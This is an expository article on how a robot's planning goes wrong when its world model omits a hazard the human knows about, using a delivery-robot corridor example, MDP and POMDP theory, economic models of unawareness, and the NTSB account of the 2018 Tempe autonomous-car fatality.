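# How a robot should act when its world model omits hazards the human knows about

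## The robot, the human and their two models

An autonomous robot plans with a world model, which describes the situations it might be in, the actions open to it, and the probability of each result. Every world model leaves things out. If the model omits a danger that the robot's user knows about, the plan that scores best in it may be one the user would never have allowed. Research on automated planning, human-robot interaction and AI safety bears on this problem, and much of it uses the word "robot" broadly. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, for example, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) use it for software agents as well as for machines with bodies.

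Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a building and can take one of two corridors. The short corridor has a maintenance hatch in its floor, which is open one day in ten. Taking this corridor is worth 8 if the hatch is closed and −50 if it is open, because the robot falls in. The long corridor has no hatch and is always worth 4. The human who sends the robot out knows which days the hatch is open, but the robot's model includes both corridors and not the hatch.

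The units are arbitrary, but a quick delivery must score higher than a slow one, and a slow one much higher than a fall.

### How the robot arrives at its plan

The standard mathematical description of such a choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out in a paper that itself begins with a robot finding its way around an office building. An MDP has four parts:

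- a set of states, S, which are the situations the model distinguishes;
- a set of actions, A;
- a transition function, T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function, R(s, a), the immediate reward the robot can expect for action a in state s.

The process is "Markov" because the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

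The robot's MDP for the two corridors has two states, "start" and "delivered", and two actions, "short" and "long". Either action leads from start to delivered with probability 1. The reward is 8 for short and 4 for long.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value is the total reward the robot can expect from following it. For a policy π the value of a state s is

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′),

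where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words: the reward for the next action, plus the value of wherever that action may lead, weighted by probability. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal in a model if no other policy has a higher expected value there. In a long task the robot can find one by working backwards, first choosing the best action for when one step remains, then for when two remain, and so on until the values settle. The corridor task has only one decision and nothing of value comes after delivery, so the sum drops out and the comparison is simply 8 against 4. The robot's optimal policy is to take the short corridor, every day.

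Kaelbling and colleagues describe planning as the search for an optimal way to behave given "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". The robot's calculation carries out that search correctly, but its model is incomplete.

The human's MDP has the same two actions but more states. It splits "start" into "start, hatch shut" and "start, hatch open", and adds the state "fallen". Taking the short corridor from "start, hatch open" leads to "fallen" with a reward of −50. The optimal policy in this model is to take the short corridor when the hatch is shut and the long one when it is open, whereas the robot's policy has only one entry for "start". The human's model is richer than the robot's, in the sense that it separates every situation the robot's model separates and some that the robot's model merges.

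This merging is called aliasing, which means that several different real situations look like the same state to the robot. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the usual perceptual example, in which a robot in a maze sees a door, but many places in the maze have a similar door and each may require a different action. For the delivery robot, a morning with a sound floor and a morning with a hole in the floor are aliased in the same way. This can happen even when its cameras are not at fault, because its model has only one starting state for both mornings.

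### States the robot cannot see

Robots often have to act without being sure what state they are in, and a well-developed theory covers this problem. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an office robot that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner and sometimes overshoots when it turns. If it reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looked the same, so it does better by remembering what it has done and seen.

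A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, extends the MDP to cover this. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. (An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the state.) Since the robot cannot read off its state, it keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every state in the model. After each action and observation it revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

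b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum is now over the states s the robot may have started from, and it gives the probability of each state the robot could be in after the action. The factor O then gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a small corridor of four cells in a row. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; if there is no room to move, the robot stays put. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three cells that are not the goal. It moves east and does not find the goal, so it now assigns probability 0.10 to the first cell, 0.45 to the second and 0.45 to the fourth. It moves east again, still without finding the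 goal, and the probabilities become 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. Although it has seen nothing distinctive, the robot now has good reason to think that it is at the eastern end.

In a POMDP the policy gives an action for each belief state, so the robot can take its uncertainty into account. It may look for a landmark or ask for directions if the information is worth the delay. Computing the exact optimal policy is usually infeasible ("wildly intractable", in Murphy's words), so in practice robots use approximations.

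A designer could model the delivery task as a POMDP with the human's two starting states, a belief of 0.9 that the hatch is shut and 0.1 that it is open, and perhaps an observation, such as a warning sign at the corridor's entrance, that shifts those numbers. But the designer would first have to include the hatch, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among states already in the model. In the four-cell corridor, no series of observations could lead the robot to believe in a fifth cell. Kaelbling and colleagues specify that the belief state gives the true probabilities because the robot computes it from a correct model of transitions and observations. The delivery robot lacks a correct model, so it assigns the open hatch zero probability.

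### Three models, not two

The robot and the human each have a model of the world. Predicting what the human will do requires a third model, which describes what the human believes the robot knows. This third model is easy to confuse with the other two. On a day when the hatch is open, the three compare as follows.

| Model | Is the hatch in it? | Result on an open day |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's model | No | The short corridor is best, at 8 |
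| The human's own model | Yes | The long corridor is best, at 4 |
| The human's picture of the robot's model | Yes, mistakenly | The robot will take the long corridor |

Sreedharan and colleagues base their account of human-aware planning on this separation. They define a planning model as a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions with preconditions and effects, an initial state, a goal and the costs of the actions. The robot's model, the human's model and the human's picture of the robot's model each have their own version of all five. The fact "the hatch is open" belongs to the human's model and to the human's picture of the robot's model, but is missing from the robot's own model. They also point out that the human's picture describes what the human expects of the robot, which the robot may be unable to do. The human expects the delivery robot to follow the rule "if the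 hatch is open, go the long way", but the robot cannot follow it because nothing in its model represents whether the hatch is open.

Earlier work made the same distinction. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) separates the robot's model of the human from the human's mental model of the robot. The robot needs the first to plan around what the human will do, and the second to anticipate how its own plan will look, since a plan that is optimal for the robot can still make no sense to the person watching. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) likewise gives the human an estimate of the robot's model that may be wrong, but only about the robot's beliefs. The planner assumes that the human knows which actions the robot can take. The corridor case requires allowing for a more basic error, about which facts the robot's model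 can represent.

*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) also includes the true model of the task, which neither the robot nor the human has. The human can be wrong about a building too, but the corridor example assumes the human is right about the hatch so that the human's model can stand in for the true one.

### Why the human says nothing

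On an open day, the human watches the robot set off. The human believes the robot's model includes the hatch, and so predicts that the robot will compare 4 with −50 and go the long way, as the human wants. Thinking a warning unnecessary, the human says nothing. But the robot's model omits the hatch, so the robot takes the short corridor.

Experience does little to correct the human's mistaken view of what the robot knows. On the nine days in ten when the hatch is shut, the human expects the robot to take the short corridor, and it does, but it would do the same if the hatch were open. The human's prediction therefore doesn't fail until the robot first falls. If the days are independent, the chance of a five-day working week without a failed prediction is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent.

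Experimental evidence shows people making this kind of assumption, though about what robots perceive rather than what their models can represent. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario from their earlier work in which a person asks a robot that is tidying the middle of a table to pass a cup from the far left. The cup is outside the robot's field of view and not yet in its world model. Participants assumed that the robot could see the cup and expected it to hand it over. People have a field of view of more than 180 degrees, while Pepper, the humanoid robot in the group's new experiment, has one of 54.4 degrees. The 41 participants in that experiment judged whether Pepper could see each of several parts and tools on a table. With nothing to indicate the robot's field of view, they were right 66 percent of the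 time, which the statistical analysis could not clearly distinguish from guessing, yet their average confidence was 5.7 out of 7. Robinson et al. (2023) also warn, in their survey *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration*, that people may assume a robot can view all of its surroundings.

*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) reports less uniform results from four experiments with 155 participants. People watched videos in which someone moved a ball from one basket to another while a curtain hung in front of a robot. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms they glanced at before it pointed to a basket, which indicated where they thought the robot believed the ball was. With an opaque curtain, 11 of 13 usable glances fitted the assumption that the robot, like a person, could not see through it. Thellman and Ziemke also concluded that when the baskets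 made telltale noises, participants expected the robot to hear the move and work out what it meant. With a transparent curtain, however, the glances split 4 to 6, no better than chance. Some people evidently doubt what a robot can see, and they might well speak up about a hatch. The numbers are small throughout because well under half of the participants in a typical trial gave a usable glance.

Thellman and Ziemke also found that people learned from watching the robot. When it kept behaving contrary to expectation, correct predictions rose from 26 percent on the first trial to about 70 percent by the third. But participants saw evidence against their assumption on every trial, while people in the corridor would see such evidence only one day in ten. Telling participants beforehand what the robot could and could not perceive may also have helped. Those who were told predicted correctly 63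 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those who were not, but the difference was too small, in a sample of that size, to rule out chance.

### The same goal

Nothing described so far requires the robot and the human to have different goals. Until there is reason to question it, we assume that they want the same outcome and differ only in what they can represent or observe.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known formal treatment of robots that serve people, describes a game in which the human's reward function determines both players' rewards, but the robot does not know that function at first and has to learn it. Games of this type are now called assistance games. The delivery robot's situation differs because it lacks knowledge about the floor rather than about what the human values.

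Later versions of the assistance game come closer to the corridor example. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), the human and the assistant each see things the other does not, so the human might privately observe that a hatch is open. But both players share a single set of possible states, which would have to include an open hatch. These games also assume that the players know a lot about each other. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which follows the usual convention, both players know the robot's initial beliefs about the human's objective, so the human can calculate what the robot believes after every move. The human in the corridor example has only a mistaken idea of what the robot believes.

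Perhaps the nearest published parallel is *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (2024). It uses the board game *Gnomes at Night*, in which two players move one token through a maze and each sees only one side of the board. They receive the same reward, but each knows only its own transition function, which describes what its moves do. A move that is open on one side may run into a wall on the other. But both players have the same grid of squares, and neither lacks a state that the other has.

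A reward function covers only the states and actions in its model. The delivery robot's function has no entry for falling through a hatch, so the robot cannot literally agree with the human that a fall is worth −50. The assumption of a common goal therefore means that the two give the same reward to every outcome both can describe, and that the robot would adopt the human's figure for any outcome added to its model. If the hatch were added and the robot could see whether it was open, the robot would go the long way on the same days as the human would.

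## A hazard that is uncertain and a hazard that is missing

Adding the hatch to the robot's model and letting the robot see whether the hatch is open are different repairs. The robot may need either repair or a different one, depending on how the hazard relates to its model. There are five cases, and several look the same from outside.

### Five cases and a test for each

Suppose the model includes the hatch, but the robot cannot see whether it is open. The robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to the hatch being open, so it values the short corridor at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−50) = 2.2 and takes the long one, worth 4. Uncertainty alone has not put this robot in danger. If its estimate were too low, at 0.05, it would value the short corridor at 5.1, take it, and sometimes fall, but it would correct the estimate given a record of the days the hatch was open.

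The model may instead include the open hatch but give it a probability of zero, or it may omit the hatch, as in the original example. Either way, the robot values the short corridor at 8 and takes it every day.

A robot can also have the hatch in its model and still fall in. Its camera may detect the open hatch while its transition function still has the short corridor leading to "delivered". Or the transition function may correctly predict a fall, but the reward function counts only the speed of the route, so the robot goes ahead anyway. This robot is the only one of the five whose goal differs from the human's.

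| Where the hazard stands | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, but unobserved | Tell the robot the hatch is shut, and it switches to the short corridor | A sensor, or more data on how often the hatch is open |
| In the model, with probability zero | The robot will stake anything on the hatch being shut | A new starting probability |
| Absent from the model | Bets on "open" and on "shut" are both worthless to the robot | A new variable |
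| In the model, but not linked to harm | Change "shut" to "open" in the model, and the predicted result stays the same | A corrected transition function, from data on falls or from a person |
| In the model, but absent from the objective | The predicted result becomes a fall, but its score stays the same | A new reward |

Correcting for a missing hazard usually takes several of these repairs. A designer who adds a variable for the hatch must also give it a probability, connect it to falling, and assign a value to a fall. Otherwise the robot just has the problem in a different row of the table.

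### Why evidence cannot supply a missing possibility

Say a warning sign stands at the entrance to the short corridor on 95 percent of the days when the hatch is open. The cleaners use the same sign, so it is also there on 5 percent of the other days. A robot that starts with a probability of 0.1 for the open hatch and sees the sign should raise it to

0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68.

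If the starting probability is zero, the top of the fraction is zero and so is the answer, however many signs the robot sees. If the hatch is absent from the model, the robot remains certain of its single starting state. If the model treats the sign itself as impossible, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the rule gives no answer. A designer might infer from this that the model is faulty, but would not learn what to add.

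Zero probability and absence lead to the same plan, but *Revealed Unawareness* (Schipper, 2010) shows that other choices can distinguish them. Suppose someone is buying a firm that may face a lawsuit. Under the first contract the buyer bears the cost of any lawsuit, and under the second the seller does. The third is like the second, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit comes. A buyer who gives the lawsuit zero probability is indifferent between the first two contracts but will refuse the third, because the extra payment looks certain. A buyer who has never conceived of the lawsuit is indifferent among all three. In Schipper's terms, an agent is unaware of an event exactly when it chooses as if both the event and its negation were irrelevant, which differs from giving the event zero probability because nobody can give both zero probability.

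Schipper acknowledges a weakness in the test. Reading the contract may make the buyer think of lawsuits, and then the choice shows little about what the buyer was unaware of before. If a robot's model is a list of variables, a designer can avoid this problem by reading the list, but that is harder if the model is learned from data.

### What an agent can say about the unforeseen

Economists began studying unawareness because contracts often fail to cover what later happens. The survey *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) defines it as a lack of conception, as opposed to a lack of information. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who has a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid the planned driveway. This person doesn't know about the regulations and doesn't know that he is ignorant of them.

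Dekel and his co-authors proved that the usual way of modelling knowledge cannot describe such a person. It uses a single set of states, Ω. An event E is a subset of Ω, K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, U(E) is the set in which the agent is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". They require three things of unawareness:

- An agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
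- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event E, so K(U(E)) is empty.
- An agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E, so U(E) lies inside U(U(E)).

A common further assumption is that the agent always knows Ω, meaning that it knows whatever is true in every state. Schipper's survey gives the proof that follows. By the third requirement, U(E) lies inside U(U(E)), and by the first, U(U(E)) lies inside ¬K(¬K(U(E))). Since K(U(E)) is empty, ¬K(U(E)) is all of Ω, so U(E) lies inside ¬K(Ω). But ¬K(Ω) is empty because the agent always knows Ω. U(E) is therefore empty too, so there is no event that the agent is unaware of.

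Rathke (2023) objects in *On the state-space model of unawareness* that an agent with real unawareness would violate the added assumption anyway, so the assumption cannot be used to refute the standard model. He replaces it with a weaker one that allows unawareness. The two sides disagree about which assumption to give up, but on either view, an agent that is unaware of something cannot fully understand the set of states an outside observer would use to describe its situation.

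*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) introduced an approach that uses several sets of states, some richer than others. A projection connects each richer set to a poorer one by dropping the facts that the poorer one cannot express. In the corridor example, "start, hatch open" and "start, hatch shut" both project to the robot's single state "start". The framework also allows each party to lack something the other has. Schipper's survey illustrates this with a firm whose owner knows of a possible lawsuit but has never thought of a possible innovation, while a potential buyer is in the opposite position. Each knows what the other is missing, whereas the human in the corridor does not know what the robot is missing.

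An agent can still suspect that its model is incomplete. Dekel and his co-authors find it quite plausible that someone might know there is something he is unaware of, and object only to the idea that he knows which event it is. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, build this suspicion into a theory of choice by adding a consequence, x, which means "none of the above". In their example, each of two medicines may succeed, fail or have a side effect nobody has imagined (x), which gives nine states, only four of them without x. The agent assigns a probability to the states involving x and a utility to x itself, which reflects fear of the unknown or excitement about it. It can even accept a bet that pays "whatever we discover", provided the bet pays this only in states where something is discovered.

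For the delivery robot, x would stand for any result of the short corridor other than delivery. If the robot gives x a probability of 0.1 there and zero in the long corridor, the short corridor is worth 7.2 + 0.1u, where u is the utility of x. The robot goes the long way only if u is below −32. It cannot tell from its experience whether u should be −50 or 0, and Karni and Vierø do not recommend a value, since they infer the utility from an agent's choices. If the robot gives x a probability of 0.1 in both corridors, the long one is worth 3.6 + 0.1u, and the short one wins by 3.6 for every value of u. Awareness of unawareness can make a robot more cautious, but it cannot direct that caution to the right corridor unless the robot has some reason, as the human does, to distrust one more than the other.

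Once the agent discovers a new possibility, it has to fit it in among the old ones. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposed a rule that keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. If the robot thought quiet mornings three times as likely as busy ones, it should still think so after learning about hatches, but the rule does not determine how much probability the hatches should get. A discovery does not always leave less to discover. In their later paper, Karni and Vierø point out that exploring the Earth left fewer places unknown, while the discovery of atoms suggested that people had been more ignorant than they thought.

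### Exploring for what is missing

A robot that suspects its model is incomplete could search for what is missing. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) works out when such a search succeeds. Its model starts from an ordinary MDP with states S and actions A, but the agent is at first aware of only some of the states, S₀, and only some of the actions available in each. The agent always has one extra action, a₀, or "explore". Exploring leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action, and it earns a higher reward when it does.

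The important quantity is the discovery probability D(j, t), the chance that the t-th attempt at exploring a state reveals a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered there and the earlier attempts found none. It can rise with t, as when someone feels for the power button on a new phone and has fewer places left to try, or fall, as when a mathematician searching for a proof begins to doubt that there is one. It stays constant for random trials.

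If the sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + … grows without limit, the agent can learn to act almost as well as if it had known every action from the start. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, then in general the agent cannot. Three cases with one undiscovered action illustrate this.

| D(1, t) | Chance of still missing the action after t attempts | Can the agent learn? |
|---|---|---|
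| 0.05 | 0.95^t | Yes |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(t + 1) | Yes |
| 1/(t + 1)² | (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)) | No, because the chance never falls to one half |

The last row is an example from Halpern and his co-authors, and it holds even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much that action is worth. How fast the agent can learn depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, the agent can learn in polynomial time, meaning the time needed rises as some fixed power of the size of the problem and the accuracy required. If it grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm, learning may take exponential time.

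The learning algorithm URMAX assigns the maximum reward to anything it has not yet tried enough times, so it tries everything. It explores each state until the discovery probabilities add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With two states, δ = 0.05 and a constant discovery probability of 0.05, that takes 102 attempts per state.

All of this concerns missing actions. Halpern and his co-authors remark that missing states cause no major problems, because an agent that knows its actions will discover new states by trying them. That is true of the delivery robot, but it discovers the state "fallen" by falling. URMAX also needs many trials before it treats an action's effects as known. For the corridor task, with three states, rewards shifted so that none is negative and a tolerance of 1, its formula requires more than 300 million trips down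 the short corridor, about a tenth of which would end in the hatch. The formula is meant to prove that polynomial time is enough, not to schedule deliveries, but it shows that the theory gives no special weight to harm done while learning.

The guarantee is even weaker if the robot cannot climb out of the hatch. Halpern and his co-authors score a policy by its long-run average reward from the worst starting state. Here that state is the bottom of the hatch, and a robot stuck there already does as well as the guarantee requires. A robot that survives its falls would learn that the short corridor is a poor choice on average, but it would still lack separate states for mornings when the hatch is open and mornings when it is shut.

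The paper concludes that human engineers should design the actions themselves where discovery is too slow. The case for supplying hazards by hand is even stronger, because the human in the corridor already knows about the hatch.

### An incomplete objective is a different fault

Much of the AI safety literature on incomplete specification is about objectives. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with L attributes that the human values and a robot whose reward covers a smaller number, J. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could still reduce it to gain more of a rewarded attribute.

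They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The human values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally. None of the four can go below zero, and their squares can't add up to more than 100, so the best possible total is 20, with each at 5. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and its reward covers only revenue and engagement. It ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1, which is worse than if the human had never switched it on.

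The loss can also be unlimited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this happens for any incomplete reward that rises with the attributes it covers, if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and some neglected attribute must be able to fall low enough.

The delivery robot has no such incentive to cause harm. It gains nothing from an open hatch, and planning harder would not make it fall more often than one day in ten. It also needs a different remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the human gains if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting level while it works. But this works only if the robot can keep those attributes constant, and a robot whose model has no state for falling cannot plan to avoid going from "upright" to "fallen". Their other remedy, in which the human revises the reward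 at regular intervals, fails for the same reason.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) contrasts systems that optimize a faulty objective too well with systems that do not work as intended. An example of the second kind is Tesla's Autopilot in several fatal crashes, where better computer vision might help. The omitted hatch fits neither category neatly, because the robot shares the human's goal and a better camera would not help it.

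### The Tempe collision

Several of these faults can occur together in a real system. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo controlled by an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report, records how the system classified her.

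| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
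| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system tracked her in some form until the crash. The car had a lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no sensor failure.

However, the system's model left out jaywalking. The system predicted where an object would go from its recent movements and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. It had a class for pedestrians but assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This omission was not quite as complete as that of the hatch from the delivery robot's model, because the system could still have predicted a crossing from the pedestrian's speed and direction if it had steadily classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

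For most of the 5.6 seconds, the problem was that the model contained the object but didn't link it to harm. The system treated anything classed as "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The system also discarded an object's past positions whenever its classification changed, so it briefly treated a woman walking toward the car's lane as a motionless object beside the lane.

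At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system correctly predicted a collision but did not brake hard. ATG was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to delay braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that, the system would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Its objective left out the benefit of hitting someone at a lower speed.

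People at ATG knew about jaywalkers. The company trained its operators with motorized dummies that simulated them, and operators told investigators they had encountered real ones during tests. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. More driving would not by itself have enabled the system to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing mid-block, because a designer had to add that goal. ATG added it after the crash. It also made the system keep an object's history when its classification changed, ended the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact.

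In ATG's simulation of the crash, the later software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. ATG had changed several things at once, so the simulation cannot show how much each fault contributed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone, and it listed ATG's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

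## Why the robot's best policy is poor by the human's standard

The delivery robot expects its plan to earn 8 a trip, but the plan earns an average of 2.2 when the days with the hatch open are included. The best policy in the human's model, which takes the long corridor only on those days, earns 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6. Omitting the hazard therefore lowers the robot's average earnings by 5.4 a trip. Some of this loss arises because the robot cannot tell whether the hatch is open, and the rest because it does not allow for a risk it could have avoided without knowing that.

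### What makes one model richer

The human's model is richer than the robot's if a map, usually written φ, takes each state in the human's model to a state in the robot's. The map must take at least one of the human's states to every state in the robot's model, and more than one to some of them. The projections of Heifetz and colleagues, which take both of the human's starting states to the robot's single state "start", are maps of this kind.

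In the corridors, φ also has to put "fallen" somewhere. Since every trip in the robot's model ends in delivery, "fallen" goes to "delivered".

The map does not determine what the robot expects to happen in a merged state. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) builds a coarse model from a fine one by giving each of the states being merged a weight. The weights sum to 1, and the coarse model's rewards and transitions are weighted averages of the fine model's. With weights of 0.9 for "shut" and 0.1 for "open", the short corridor is worth 2.2 in the coarse model, and the robot takes the long one. That robot's model would still not include a hatch, like the original's, but its values would be right on average. The original robot's value of 8 corresponds to a weight of 1 on "shut" and 0 on "open".

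If each model includes something the other lacks, as with the owner and the buyer of the firm, neither model is richer. In the framework of Heifetz and colleagues, any two such sets of states have a combined set that can express everything that either one can.

### Comparing what the two can observe

Observations need a separate comparison because they can be unreliable. The standard one comes from *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), by the statistician David Blackwell. It counts one signal as more informative than another if someone with the first can achieve any expected results that someone with the second can, whatever the available actions and their losses.

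Checking every possible decision is impractical, but an equivalent test is whether someone with the first signal could produce the second just by adding noise. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) calls the noisier signal a garbling of the other. A garbling rule turns each reading of the first signal into a random reading of the second, and the results must match the second signal's probabilities in every state of the world. In 1951 Blackwell proved that a signal is always at least as informative as its garblings, and that the converse holds when the world has only two possible states. Others extended the converse to signals with finitely many readings, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

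The warning sign from the previous section stands in the short corridor on 95 percent of days when the hatch is open and 5 percent of other days, so it doesn't fully reveal the state of the hatch. Anyone who can see the hatch could imitate the sign with a biased coin, so seeing the hatch is at least as good as seeing the sign, however bad a fall is. With a complete model, a robot that could see only the sign would do best to take the short corridor when the sign was absent, averaging 0.14 × 4 + 0.855 × 8 + 0.005 × (−50) = 7.15. It would average 7.6 if it saw the hatch and 4 if it saw neither.

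The ordering is hard to satisfy, as *Weighted Garbling* (2024) points out, and it leaves many pairs of signals unranked. For example, a more cautious cleaner might put a sign out on every open day and on 20 percent of the others. A robot relying on this sign would average 6.88, less than with the original sign. But if the penalty for a fall were 500 instead of 50, the robot would still average 6.88 with the cautious cleaner's sign and only 4.90 with the original. Neither sign is a noisier version of the other, so which is better depends on the payoffs.

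A signal can also be informative but too weak to change what the robot should do. If the sign stood there on 55 percent of the days when the hatch was open and 45 percent of other days, its absence would lower the chance of an open hatch only from 10 percent to 8.3 percent. The robot should still take the long corridor, so the sign would be useless to it.

All these figures are for a robot that understands what the signal is about. The original robot's model has no hatch, so the robot cannot connect the sign to one and still earns 2.2. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can have negative value for an agent that is unaware of some events, even if it has correct probabilities for the events it is aware of. In Galanis's model, the agent misreads what changes in its own awareness reveal.

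The corridor example shows the same result more simply. Suppose crowds fill the short corridor six days in ten and make a trip through it worth 0. A robot that cannot detect crowds values the short corridor at 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so it always goes the long way and earns 4. If it gets a perfectly accurate crowd sensor, it takes the short corridor on quiet days. But people stay away when the hatch is open, so the hatch is open only on quiet days, and on a quarter of them. Counting the hatch, the short corridor is worth an average of −6.5 on a quiet day, so adding the sensor lowers the robot's average from 4 to −0.2 per trip.

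### Dividing the loss in two

The best blind policy is the one with the highest true value among those that use only what the robot can observe. In the original example the robot observes nothing relevant, so the choice is between always short, at 2.2, and always long, at 4. The total loss then divides as follows:

full-information value − robot's value = (full-information value − best blind value) + (best blind value − robot's value),

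or 7.6 − 2.2 = (7.6 − 4) + (4 − 2.2), which is 5.4 = 3.6 + 1.8.

Neither part can be negative, because a fully informed agent could always copy the best blind policy, and the robot's own plan is one of the blind policies. The 3.6 is an information loss, which better planning can't recover unless the robot finds out each morning whether the hatch is open. The 1.8 is a model loss, which the robot could recover without a new sensor by giving the short corridor its true average value.

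The division of the total depends on how often the hatch is open. If the hatch is open with probability p, the short corridor is worth 8 − 58p to a robot that cannot see the hatch. This value equals 4 when p = 4/58, or about 6.9 percent.

| Days with the hatch open | Best blind choice | Total loss | Information loss | Model loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Short | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0 |
| 5% | Short | 2.70 | 2.70 | 0 |
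| 10% | Long | 5.40 | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| 30% | Long | 16.20 | 2.80 | 13.40 |

The total loss is always 54p, because the robot loses the difference between 4 and −50 on each day the hatch is open. All of this loss comes from missing information when the hatch is rarely open, but most of it comes from the robot's model when the hatch is often open, since even a robot that can't see whether the hatch is open should then know to keep away.

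At 5 percent, adding the hatch to the model would not by itself change the robot's behavior. Adding only a hatch detector wouldn't change it either, because the robot would have no use for the reading. The two repairs together recover 2.70 a trip, so a zero in the last column doesn't mean that the model can stay as it is.

Some people would object to a robot that knowingly accepts a fall one day in twenty. They either reject average value as the standard or think a fall is worse than −50. At that 5 percent rate, the long corridor becomes the best blind choice once a fall is valued below −72.

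Economists have a version of this division. In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2013) defines the value of awareness as the gain from taking all possible states into account, and the value of information as the further gain from learning which state is the true one. He proves that the two add up to a constant if the best achievable result in each state stays the same, so changing the other options can only change how the total is split between them.

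Suppose the robot in the corridor example can also crawl down the short corridor, testing the floor as it goes, for a value of 6 if the hatch is shut and 3 if it is open. The total loss is still 5.4, because neither a fully informed robot nor the original robot would crawl. Crawling is now the best blind policy, with a value of 5.7, so the information loss falls to 1.9 and the model loss rises to 3.5. A precaution that gives up little value makes it more useful to know that a hazard exists and less useful to know when it is present.

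Quiggin also considers a decision-maker who chooses only among options whose results do not depend on distinctions he cannot draw. A robot following this rule would take the long corridor, and if the hatch is open one day in ten, it would lose nothing through its model. But to apply the rule, the robot would have to know that the result of the short corridor varies, and a robot with no hatch in its model believes that the results of both corridors are fixed.

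### Bounds on the loss

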